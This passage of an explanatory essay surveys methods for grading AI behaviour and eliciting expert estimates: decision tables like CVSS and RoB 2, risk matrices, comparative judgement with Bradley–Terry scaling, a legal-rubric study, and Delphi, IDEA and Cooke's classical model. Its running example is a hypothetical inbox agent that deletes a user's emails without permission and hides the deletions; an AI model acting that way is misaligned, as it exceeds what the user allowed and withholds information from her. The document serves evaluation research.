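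The rise from under 1% to 26% also looks different depending on how one summarises the levels. Suppose the only change between February and August was that a quarter of the work moved from level 3 to level 4. The share at level 4 would have grown more than twentyfold, while the average level rose by 0.25. The share is the better summary if the step from directing to supervising is what matters for safety. However, a small shift can change the share a lot when much of the work sits just below level 4, and the share hardly changes when work moves from level 1 to level 3.

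A percentage of work also depends on how someone divides the work into tasks. If three of ten equally weighted tasks are at level 4, the share is 30%. Splitting one of those three into three smaller tasks, all still at level 4, raises the share to five in twelve, or 42%, although the research hasn't changed. Weighting tasks by hours would prevent this, but then someone has to estimate the hours, and a task that AI has made quick would count for less.

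According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic also acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Model judges can favour their own output, and here a Claude model rated how much Claude had done. The records are difficult for human evaluators too, because when someone writes on Slack that Claude fixed a training run, the message may leave out the six corrections an engineer made along the way.

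Better access to the evidence may not settle such questions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. METR saw non-public evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative from the published version. Much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain.

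METR's question also differed from the one the index addresses, and answering one doesn't answer the other. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time, and everything else took as long as before and had to happen in sequence, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. It could go much faster if AI also speeds up the other 74%, or hardly faster if people use the saved time for checking. Researchers who want to measure the speed-up often survey laboratory staff, but those estimates have their own problems.

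### Decision tables

A decision table avoids the trouble with the overnight training run because evaluators judge each consideration separately. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to grade software flaws from 0 to 10, works this way. Evaluators answer questions rather than choosing the number themselves. The questions include whether an attacker can reach the system over a network, whether the attack needs a user account, whether another person has to take part, and how much the attack harms the confidentiality of data.

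FIRST, the international association of security teams that maintains CVSS, published version 4.0 in 2023. It allows about 15 million combinations of answers, too many to grade one by one, so FIRST grouped them into 270 sets of roughly equal severity. Experts compared representatives of these sets, and their comparisons produced an order from least to most severe. Experts then decided where in this order to place the boundaries between Low, Medium, High and Critical. FIRST spread the sets over the scores available in each band, and a small adjustment separates combinations within a set. The table therefore contains the experts' opinions about severity, and the person who grades a new flaw in principle contributes only facts about it.

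Under one of the grouping rules, a single fact can change a flaw's severity band. A flaw belongs to the top group for ease of attack only if the attacker can strike over a network, needs no account, and needs no action from anyone else. If a flaw meets all three conditions, requires no special circumstances, and exposes everything on the affected system but nothing beyond it, it scores 9.3, which is Critical. If the evaluator decides that a victim first has to open a web page, the flaw drops into the next group and is only High. Many organisations set repair deadlines by these bands.

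Evaluators disagree about this kind of fact. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users about widespread types of vulnerability and found inconsistent answers on three of the questions: where an attack can come from (Attack Vector), whether another person has to take part (User Interaction), and whether the damage extends beyond the flawed component (Scope). One of the vulnerabilities was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page that runs in the browser of anyone who visits. It isn't obvious whether visiting the page counts as taking part.

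The inconsistencies had more to do with features of CVSS itself, such as problematic questions, than with the evaluators' experience or their knowledge of its documents, so training alone is unlikely to remove them. Wunder and colleagues also had 59 participants grade the same vulnerabilities a second time, and 68% gave different severity ratings.

These users worked with an earlier version of CVSS. Version 4.0 replaces Scope with separate questions about damage to the flawed system and to other systems, and it divides user interaction into none, passive and active. Visiting an infected page now fits under "passive", but evaluators can disagree about the new boundary between passive and active.

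Medical researchers have tested a similar scheme more directly. In 2019, Cochrane, an international network that reviews evidence on treatments, published version 2 of its risk-of-bias tool. The tool, RoB 2, grades the risk that flaws in how researchers ran or reported a randomised trial distorted a result. Evaluators answer up to 22 questions in five areas, such as missing data and the assignment of patients to treatments. They can answer yes, probably yes, probably no, no, or no information. A flow chart for each area converts the answers into low risk, some concerns or high risk, and the worst area largely determines the overall grade. Evaluators may overrule a chart if they think its result is wrong.

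One question asks whether the people enrolling patients were unable to foresee which treatment the next patient would get. If the answer is "no" or "probably no", the chart returns high risk for that area whatever the other answers are. If it is "no information" and nothing else looks wrong, the chart returns some concerns. "Yes" and "probably yes" count the same, so two evaluators who differ only in how confidently they say yes will agree on the grade. But if a trial report has one vague sentence about sealed envelopes, an evaluator who reads it as "no information" and another who reads it as "probably no" will end up a whole grade apart.

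Silvia Minozzi and colleagues tested the tool in 2020 by having four evaluators grade one result from each of 70 trials. Agreement on the overall grade was barely better than chance (kappa 0.16), although the evaluators spent an average of 28 minutes on each result. Agreement on the assignment of patients was higher (kappa 0.45).

The rule that the worst area decides can by itself turn fair agreement on the parts into poor agreement on the whole. Suppose that a trial has no real fault, and that each evaluator wrongly raises a concern in any given area 10% of the time, independently of the others. In a single area, two evaluators agree with probability

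$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

An evaluator gives a clean overall grade only after raising no concern in any of the five areas, which happens with probability $0.9^5 = 0.59$. The probability that two evaluators agree overall is then

$$0.59^2 + 0.41^2 \approx 0.52$$

Cochrane does not average the five areas because one serious fault can ruin an otherwise sound trial, and averaging would reduce the effect of any single concern on the grade.

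In a later study, Minozzi and colleagues wrote instructions for answering the questions in one review, of cannabis-based treatments for multiple sclerosis. Before the instructions, the four evaluators' overall grades agreed no better than chance. Afterwards agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.42. The flow charts hadn't changed, so the improvement came from how the evaluators answered the questions. Practice may explain part of it, since the evaluators had already graded some trials together and there was no control group. A team reviewing another treatment would have to write its own instructions. For the inbox agent, the equivalent would be a page specifying whether an email in the trash folder counts as recoverable and whether a mention in a log file counts as a report.

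### Risk matrices

Even when evaluators answer every question correctly, the table can rank items in the wrong order. The best-known demonstration concerns risk matrices, which are lookup tables that organisations use to rank hazards. The evaluator picks one band for how likely an event is and another for how bad it would be, and the cell where they meet gives the grade.

Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, showed in 2008 that such a table can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. This can happen even when the table has only two bands per question. In his example, probability and loss each run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5. A risk is low if both values are below 0.5, high if both are above, and medium otherwise. The size of a risk is its expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the loss.

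| Risk | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Grade from the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| B | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| C | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

The largest of the three risks gets the lowest grade. In each row, probability and loss add up to 0.75, so the likelier events are milder. Among all risks that fit this pattern, a low grade requires both values to lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and their product is then above 0.125. A medium grade requires one value above 0.5, which leaves less than 0.25 for the other and a product below 0.125. Every risk graded medium is therefore smaller than every risk graded low. Cox called such matrices potentially "worse than useless" because an organisation that spent its money on the medium risks first would do worse than one that chose at random.

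The same matrix would rank risks sensibly if likelier events were also more harmful. But in practice, serious harms are often rare and minor ones frequent. For example, an AI agent might often archive a message without permission, which does the user almost no harm, and very occasionally destroy something she needs.

Finer bands reduce the errors but can't remove them, because each cell still covers a range of products that overlaps with the ranges of other cells. Someone who knows the probability and the loss can multiply them instead. Defenders of risk matrices can reply that people use matrices because they lack those numbers, and that rough bands are better than invented decimals. They can also reject expected loss as the standard, since an organisation that fears one catastrophe more than many small losses with the same total may want to rank a rare disaster higher than its expected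 loss implies. In that case, the table's author should state the standard and check the table's order against it by working out a few cases in full, as above.

### Answers near a boundary

The table for the inbox agent has boundaries of the same kind, but they are inside its questions. Suppose the email service empties the trash folder after 30 days. One evaluator says the user can undo the deletion, because the emails are still there. Another says she can't in any practical sense, because nobody told her about the deletion and she won't look in time. Both have read the same transcript and agree on every event. The table gives a 3 for the first evaluator's answers and a 4 for the second's.

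Doubt about a different question can change the grade more. The user asked the agent to "suggest" messages for deletion. Most evaluators would say that she kept the decision for herself, but someone might read the request as a loose way of asking for a tidy inbox. Changing that one answer from yes to no lowers the grade from 3 to 1. Under the weighted rubric, the same doubt could lower the authority score from 4 to 2 and the overall grade from 3 to 2. Yes-or-no questions have no middle position, so an evaluator who is almost evenly torn gives the same answer as one who is certain. The larger drop may still be right if deciding for someone is much worse than doing a little more than she asked, but evaluators then need to be able to answer the question reliably.

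The table guarantees that the same answers always produce the same grade. Anyone who enters yes, yes, yes and no gets a 3. Evaluators can no longer weigh the same facts differently, but they can still disagree about what the facts are, and the grades can hide this. The inbox table returns a 2 for a recoverable deletion that the agent reported, and also for an irreversible step in a matter that the user hadn't reserved for herself. Two evaluators could choose these different rows for one transcript and still give the same grade, so anyone who tests a lookup scheme should calculate agreement on the answers as well as on the grades.

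Publishing the answers, like publishing criterion scores, lets others find the step they dispute. CVSS records every answer in a short string of letters for this purpose. Evaluators can also mark an answer as uncertain, look up the grade under both possible answers, and report "3 or 4" when the results differ. Anthropic could do the same for a percentage such as the Automation Index by counting the borderline work first at level 3 and then at level 4, and publishing both shares.

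## Comparing two items instead of scoring one

An evaluator who can't decide between a 3 and a 4 for one transcript may still find it easy to say which of two transcripts is worse. In comparative judgement, evaluators see two items at a time and pick the one with more of the quality in question. A statistical model then turns many such choices into a scale, so nobody has to define each score in advance.

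### Why comparing might be easier

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that a person's impression of the same thing varies from one occasion to the next. A sample of handwriting looks a little better on one day than on another. If two samples differ a lot in quality, this variation rarely changes which one looks better, but if they are close, it often does. The share of occasions on which someone prefers the first sample therefore indicates how far apart the two are:

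$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the positions of the two samples on the scale, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ measure how much the impression of each varies. The correlation $r$ is positive if the two impressions tend to rise and fall together. The share of judgements in favour of the first sample determines $x_{12}$, which is 0 for 50% and 1 for 84%.

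Thurstone's example of a positive correlation is a judge in a generous mood, to whom both samples look better than usual. The mood affects each impression but largely cancels out of the difference. Similarly, an evaluator who is always strict and one who is always lenient give different grades but can still agree on which transcript is worse. Variation that affects only one item does not cancel. If the two impressions vary independently and equally, the difference between them varies about 1.4 times as much as either one.

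Later researchers credit Thurstone with a broader claim, that people are consistent when they compare things and inconsistent when they judge one thing alone. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, give the example that people's guesses at the weight of a single object vary, but they agree on which of two objects is heavier. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, object that the literature treats this psychological basis superficially. Essays and transcripts, unlike weights, also have several qualities, so one item can be better than another in some and worse in others.

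In *The validity of comparative judgement*, Jones and Inglis (2023) reply that researchers have to test the method's validity in each setting, and that their own results are promising. Some of those results also show the method's limits. Postgraduates who had not studied mathematics since the age of 16 made unreliable comparisons of mathematical work, and the scores from their comparisons agreed only modestly with those from mathematicians' comparisons. When judges compared primary pupils' work in mathematics, the pupils' writing skills predicted the scores as well as their numeracy did.

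Another objection is that the benefit of comparison comes from the statistics used to analyse the judgements. In 2018, Benton and Gallacher applied similar statistics to ordinary essay marks and concluded that the statistics explained much of comparison's apparent advantage. *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* reports the reverse test, using the raw scores from published comparison studies without the statistical model. Reliability and validity fell in only about a fifth of cases, so comparisons often work without the model. This doesn't rule out Benton and Gallacher's point that better statistics would improve ordinary marks too.

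### From wins to a scale

Most researchers now use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item $i$ a scale value $\theta_i$, and the probability that evaluators choose $i$ over $j$ depends only on the difference between their values:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

Suppose evaluators compare three transcripts of the inbox agent (A, B and C) in pairs, 15 times per pair. Each time, they choose the transcript in which the agent exceeded its instructions more seriously, and that transcript gets a "win".

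| Transcript | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| B | 5 | – | 10 | 15 |
| C | 3 | 5 | – | 8 |

The fitting is easier with strengths $s_i = e^{\theta_i}$. Start with a strength of 1 for each transcript, then update each one repeatedly, where $W_i$ is the number of wins and $N_{ij}$ the number of times evaluators compared $i$ with $j$:

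$$s_i \leftarrow \frac{W_i}{\sum_j \dfrac{N_{ij}}{s_i + s_j}}$$

The first update gives A a strength of 22 / (15/2 + 15/2) = 1.47, leaves B at 1 and lowers C to 0.53. After more rounds the strengths settle in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. The model predicts that A beats B with probability 4/6, or 10 times in 15, and beats C with probability 4/5, or 12 times in 15. It fits these invented counts exactly but would fit real ones only roughly. Taking logarithms and centring the results on zero gives scale values of 0.69 for A, 0 for B and −0.69 for C.

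The values are still imprecise. The formula that Jones and Davies give puts the standard error of each at about 0.4, even though every transcript was compared 30 times. They cite a common guideline of ten comparisons per item, so 100 transcripts would need about 1,000 comparisons, far fewer than the 4,950 possible pairs. They also advise choosing pairs at random, because algorithms that choose them based on earlier results can make the scale look more reliable than it is. The basic model treats all evaluators alike, but some versions, such as the one in *Who can we trust?* (2026), also estimate how reliable each model judge's comparisons are.

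### A direct test with practising lawyers

For the JudgmentBench dataset, Yang and colleagues had the same group of lawyers judge answers using both rubrics and comparisons. They took 30 tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief, from a collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey. Of these, 14 were on litigation and 16 on business transactions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers at three levels of quality. Its prompt listed six criteria (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance) and set all six to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The researchers generated 50 versions for each task at each level.

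The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the task's rubric or compared all three pairs, with no ties allowed. Lawyers alternated between the methods from task to task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| Result | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
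| Single judgements that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks that ranked good above intermediate | 93% | 60% |
| Tasks that ranked excellent above good | 83% | 53% |
| Tasks that ranked excellent above intermediate | 97% | 57% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.74 minutes |

Comparisons recovered the intended order almost perfectly and rubrics hardly at all when measured by rank correlation, but comparisons were only moderately better when measured by the share of single judgements that were right. Both measures use the same judgements, but the rank correlation pools all the lawyers' judgements on a task first. There were about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels on each task. If each comparison is independent and has a 0.669 probability of being right, the majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. With a probability of 0.542, the majority would be right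 only about 64% of the time. Pooling thus widens a gap of 13 percentage points to 29.

The rank correlation is the better guide for someone who can collect many judgements per task, and the share of single judgements is better for someone who will ask one lawyer once. Yang and colleagues point out that collecting more rubric scores wouldn't necessarily help, because the average settles on whatever order the rubric rewards, which may not be the intended one.

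The results also varied between groups of tasks and lawyers. On litigation tasks, the rank correlation was 0.96 for comparisons and 0.43 for rubrics. On transactional tasks, the correlations were 0.86 and −0.09, so the rubric scores contained almost no information about the intended order. Lawyers with four to seven years' experience preferred the higher level in 74% of comparisons, but the seven lawyers with at least 20 years' experience did so in only 56%. The most senior lawyers may have been less careful, or they may value qualities that the prompts didn't vary.

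Eight model judges also did better with comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the higher level 89.0% of the time when comparing and 46.5% when using rubrics. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 59.9% and 42.7%. GPT-5.4 did poorly with rubrics partly because they deducted points for faults such as irrelevant material. It gave the better answers more points but also deducted more from them, perhaps because they were longer and offered more to criticise. Without the deductions, its scores ranked excellent above intermediate on 83% of tasks, up from 37%. For the lawyers' scores, removing deductions raised this share only from 57% to 63%.

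### How far the lawyers' result carries

All these figures were calculated by taking the order in the prompts as correct. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience found the differences between the levels realistic. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 compare answers from neighbouring levels, and it chose the higher-level answer 69 and 67 times out of 100. This second check used comparison, one of the two methods under test.

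Length is a more serious problem, since rewriting the weaker answers to be longer cut lawyers' preference for the excellent ones from 70.3% to 43.7%. If the rewriting only reversed the effect of length, the midpoint of 57.0% estimates how often lawyers would choose the excellent answer if length had no effect (95% confidence interval about 51% to 63%). This estimate is not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. However, the two figures come from different sets of judgements, and the researchers didn't have lawyers score the lengthened answers with rubrics, so it is unclear how much of comparison's advantage would remain if the answers were equally long.

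The rubrics came with the tasks and weren't designed to separate these three levels. On any single criterion, answers from two different levels received the same points about three-quarters of the time. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the items matched one of the six qualities in the prompts, but most of those concerned completeness. A rubric with more items on nuance or judgement might have narrowed the gap. Defenders of comparison can reply that experts wrote these rubrics and that such qualities are hard to write as criteria.

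Changing all six qualities together may also have made overall comparisons easier than usual, because real work is often strong in one respect and weak in another. Yang and colleagues tested such mixed answers with GPT-5.4, but not with lawyers. GPT-5.4 favoured the answer with the higher average quality 58% of the time when comparing answers and 45% of the time when using rubrics, a gap similar to the one on the original answers. The study gives good reason to try comparisons where experts can recognise quality but struggle to define it. It does not show that comparisons would outperform a well-designed rubric by as much.

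### Reasons are harder to inspect

If the developer of the inbox agent disputes a rubric score, the evaluator can point to a criterion, but a scale value of 0.69 can't be broken down into criteria. Jones and Davies acknowledge that comparison leaves no record of how evaluators decided, though evaluators can add comments, and researchers can check afterwards which features of the items predict the scale values. A comment such as "A is worse because it hid the deletions" explains one choice, but A's position depends on 30 choices, possibly made by different people for different reasons.

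Researchers also know relatively little about how people make these choices. *How do judges in comparative judgement exercises make their judgements* describes examiners thinking aloud as they compared scripts. Some examiners find that they can only compare two scripts by marking both, even when told not to, so their comparisons depend on a marking scheme that nobody else can see.

### Preferences that go in circles

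An evaluator can judge A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. This can happen even if the evaluator follows a fixed rule. Suppose that three transcripts receive these scores under the inbox rubric, and that the evaluator always picks the transcript that is worse on more criteria:

| Transcript | Authority | Reversibility | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 4 |
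| C | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Comparing items in pairs can produce a cycle. For example, an evaluator may judge A worse than B on authority and reversibility, B worse than C on authority and disclosure, and C worse than A on reversibility and disclosure. No ranking fits all three judgements. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out that separate scores can't produce such a cycle, because numbers always have an order.

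The Bradley–Terry model can hide the problem. Suppose evaluators in the earlier example had chosen A over B all 15 times, B over C all 15 times, and C over A 8 times out of 15. The totals would still be 22, 15 and 8 wins. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the model's scale values depend only on these totals, so they would again be 0.69, 0 and −0.69. They wouldn't show that most evaluators had chosen C over A.

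A separate check is therefore necessary. The statisticians Kendall and Smith devised a coefficient of consistency, which counts the circular sets of three, $T$, and compares them with the largest possible number:

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

Ten transcripts form 120 sets of three, of which at most 40 can be circular. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would produce 30 circular sets on average, which gives a coefficient of 0.25. An evaluator with no circular sets has a coefficient of 1.

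The coefficient needs no ground truth, but a value of 1 is not enough to make a ranking trustworthy. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a judge that picks a random order for each run and answers every comparison accordingly. Its answers are perfectly consistent within each run, but its rankings from different runs are unrelated. The researchers tested three language models on ranking people for housing support and patients for emergency care. Llama gave the most consistent answers within a run, while Qwen's rankings changed least between runs. A judge that always ranked cases by the length of their descriptions would pass both checks.

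How often circles occur depends on the judge, the items and the definition. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that inconsistent orderings were generally more common when the compared systems were more alike, and that GPT-3.5-Turbo produced more of them than GPT-4-Turbo. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) tested six newer but mostly small models on 200 school texts and 200 student essays. They showed each pair in both orders and counted it as a tie if the verdict changed. For every model, 0.0% of sets of three were true circles.

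Nearly all the violations involved ties, where a judge couldn't separate A from B or B from C but did separate A from C. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts this pattern as an inconsistency, but it can be reasonable, because two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

Brocai and Becker also found that unstable verdicts on close pairs do little harm to a ranking. On the school texts, the small model Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in only 22% of pairs when the two texts swapped places, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings correlated about equally well with the teachers' ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69. Gemma's verdicts were more stable on pairs that were far apart, and those pairs determine most of the ranking. Close pairs matter more when a decision depends on a cutoff, because the transcripts just above and below it are the hardest to tell apart.

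### Tying the scale to grades

A comparative scale doesn't set boundaries between grades. Adding 5 to every scale value leaves the differences between values unchanged, so the predicted probabilities stay the same too. If the agent had behaved perfectly in A, B and C, evaluators without the option of a tie would still have had to call one transcript in each pair worse. A company that wants to withdraw access from any agent at grade 3 or above can't tell from the scale values alone whether all three transcripts reach that grade or none do.

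Anchor items are a few transcripts whose grades a panel agrees on in advance, and they supply the missing reference points. For example, the panel may decide that transcript P is just serious enough for a 3 and transcript Q just serious enough for a 4. Evaluators then compare P and Q with the other transcripts, without knowing which ones are anchors, and the model places all five on one scale. Suppose A, B and C keep their values, P lands at −0.30 and Q lands at 1.20. A and B lie between the anchors, so both get a 3. C lies below P, so it gets a 2 or less, and another anchor at the boundary between 1 and 2 could show whether it gets a 2.

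The model also shows how certain each grade is. B is 0.30 above P, so evaluators would call B worse than P only about 57% of the time. The standard error is about 0.4, so B could easily belong on the other side of the boundary.

Jones and Davies describe several uses of anchors in schools. Researchers have included official boundary scripts to tie comparisons to national standards, and work graded in earlier rounds to link new pupils to previous ones. Others have used comparisons to build a set of examples with known positions for teachers to use when assessing new writing. The experts behind CVSS 4.0 likewise ordered the flaws before setting its severity boundaries.

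The panel's grades for P and Q are also judgements made without an answer key. If the panel was too lenient about P, every transcript near that boundary may get the wrong grade, however consistent the comparisons are. Using several anchors at each boundary limits the damage from one bad choice and helps the panel notice it. If three anchors for the start of grade 3 rank close together and a fourth ranks above Q, the panel should recheck the fourth before using it to grade anything.

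## Eliciting numbers from experts

A comparative scale with anchors can show how serious each breach by the inbox agent was. A company deciding whether to keep the agent also needs to know how often it will overstep. If the company asks its engineers how risky the agent is, one may say "fairly", another "5%", and another that it depends on the inbox. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining specialists' estimates and how uncertain the specialists are about them.

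### What a protocol adds

The first step in an elicitation protocol is to define the quantity. "How risky is the agent?" could become "In how many of the next 1,000 requests to list messages will the agent delete at least one message without permission?" A useful check is whether someone who knew everything that would happen could answer without asking what the question means. That person would still have to ask whether moving a message to the trash folder counts as deleting it, so the question needs to specify that.

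Experts give a range as well as a best guess, because two engineers might both guess 20 deletions while one thinks 15 to 30 plausible and the other 1 to 300. They often give three values, called quantiles. The expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of being below the lowest value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 95% chance of being below the highest, so the outer two values form a 90% range.

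Experts give their first estimates privately, because people who hear someone else's number first tend to stay close to it, especially if it comes from someone senior. They then discuss the question, share evidence and notice where they understood it differently, after which they can revise their estimates. The organiser also needs a rule for combining the answers, preferably chosen before anyone has seen them.

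### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire without ever meeting, and a coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons behind them. The experts then answer again, usually for two or more rounds, and the median of the last round normally becomes the group's estimate.

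In an early study, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to reduce American munitions production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five rounds and some corrections by the researchers, the range was 167 to 360. The narrower range could mean that the experts learned from one another's reasoning, or that those with unusual answers gave in to the majority.

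The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) lets the experts talk. Each one first privately gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies in the range. Because people choose different levels of confidence, the organiser converts the ranges to a common one. Suppose an engineer gives a low of 10, a high of 40 and a best guess of 20, and is 60% confident. For a 90% range, the organiser multiplies the distances from the best guess by 90/60:

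$$20 - 1.5 \times 10 = 5 \qquad\qquad 20 + 1.5 \times 20 = 50$$

This is only a rough convention, because real uncertainty doesn't have to widen in proportion to confidence. The group discusses why the answers differ, without having to agree, and each expert then privately gives a second estimate. The organiser averages these, usually with equal weights.

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also begins with private estimates and a discussion, but the experts finish by agreeing on a single probability distribution. A facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. One person's good argument can then outweigh the opinions of five others, which wouldn't happen with an average. However, anyone who dominated the discussion also helps decide what the observer would believe, so the result depends heavily on the facilitator.

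| Protocol | Contact between experts | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous written summaries | Median of the last round |
| IDEA | Discussion after private estimates | Average of second private estimates |
| SHELF | Discussion after private estimates | Distribution agreed by the group |

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

None of these protocols requires testing how well the experts estimate, but the classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, does. Experts answer the question of interest along with seed questions from their own field, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. Their performance on the seed questions determines how much their other answers count.

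An expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for a question divide the possible answers into four bands. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert would have 5% of the true answers fall below the 5% quantile, 45% in each middle band and 5% above the 95% quantile. Suppose an expert called Ana answers ten seed questions, and two of the true answers fall in her lowest band, three in each middle band and two in her highest.

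| Band | Expected share $p_i$ | Ana's share $s_i$ | $s_i \ln(s_i/p_i)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.277 |
| 5% to 50% | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.122 |
| 50% to 95% | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.122 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.277 |

The last column adds up to 0.311, which measures how far her shares are from the expected ones. Cooke multiplies this by twice the number of questions, $N$, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom:

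$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\sum_i s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right) = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 6.22\right) \approx 0.10$$

Ana's calibration score is therefore about 0.10, which means that a well-calibrated expert would have a record at least this far from the expected shares roughly one time in ten. This score overstates her calibration because the chi-squared approximation is poor for so few questions. If each of her 90% ranges had a 90% chance of containing the true answer, she would miss four or more out of ten only about 1.3% of the time.

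The score falls quickly as misses increase. One more miss at each end, leaving two answers in each middle band, lowers it from 0.10 to 0.0018. The best possible record with ten questions is one answer below the range, four in each middle band and one above, which scores 0.83.

An expert could avoid most misses by giving enormous ranges, so the model also scores information, meaning how concentrated the estimates are. For each question, the analyst sets a background range that covers all the experts' values with some margin, and calculates the share of it, $r_i$, that each band takes up:

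$$I = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

If the background range is 0 to 100, quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15, and quantiles of 10, 50 and 90 score only 0.04. The true answer plays no part in this calculation. The analyst averages the information scores over the questions and multiplies the average by the calibration score to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get no weight. With a cut-off of 0.05, a panel of three might look like this:

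| Expert | Answers in the four bands | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 27% |
| Ben | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 73% |
| Carla | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 2.0 | 0.0036 | 0% |

Carla gives the narrowest ranges but would have a weight of only about 1% even without the cut-off. Calibration scores can differ by factors of hundreds, so they usually affect the weights far more than information scores do.

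The analyst then applies the weights to the experts' whole distributions. Averaging their quantiles instead can give a range that the experts consider very unlikely. If one engineer expects 10 to 20 deletions and another 80 to 90, averaging the endpoints gives 45 to 55. Averaging the distributions keeps both possibilities, with a range of roughly 10 to 90.

### Whether performance weights work

Cooke and his colleagues have collected 33 professional elicitations conducted since 2006, with 320 experts. Of the experts, 227 had a calibration score below 0.05, and half scored below 0.005. But 25 of the 33 panels had at least one expert who scored above 0.05, so there was often an expert whose judgements deserved more weight.

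The researchers scored each way of combining the answers by multiplying its calibration and information scores. Performance weights scored highest in 26 studies, averaged quantiles in four and equal weights in three. This comparison favours performance weights because it tests them on the same questions used to set them. It also uses Cooke's own measure of success, and practitioners of his method produced nearly all the data.

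A fairer test sets the weights using some seed questions and scores them on the rest. The decision analyst Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and reported in 2008 that performance weights had no clear advantage over equal weights. Cooke replied that this procedure works against performance weights. If Ana did badly on question 7, leaving it out raises her weight, and the test then applies that higher weight to question 7. Later researchers split the questions in every possible way and found that performance weights still beat equal weights overall, though calibration fell on the new questions. The evidence so far supports using performance weights on questions similar to the seeds.

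The organiser can't easily save effort by asking the experts who among them is best. In the few studies that tried this, the experts whom their peers ranked higher tended to perform worse. Weighting experts by how often other researchers cite them did about as well as weighting them equally.

A bigger worry is that the seed questions may not resemble the question nobody can answer. In one of Cooke's early studies, performance on general-knowledge questions did not predict performance on questions from the experts' own field, so the topic of the seeds matters. For the inbox agent, the company could use deletion rates from earlier months or other offices, which closely resemble what it wants to know. Someone asking whether AI will automate most research within five years has to use questions that resolve sooner, such as next quarter's benchmark scores. An expert might predict those well from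 the recent trend without knowing whether the trend will continue.

Supporters of the classical model can reply that equal weighting also assumes something, which is that the experts' records are irrelevant to the harder question. Carla often missed on easier questions, and that is a reason to doubt her narrow range on a harder one. Ben's good record is weaker evidence that his range will be right, especially if the harder question is about something unprecedented.

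### Anthropic's staff survey

AI companies sometimes use staff opinions to decide how dangerous a model is. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Most of its tests of the model's ability to work autonomously had become too easy to be informative, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, concludes that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

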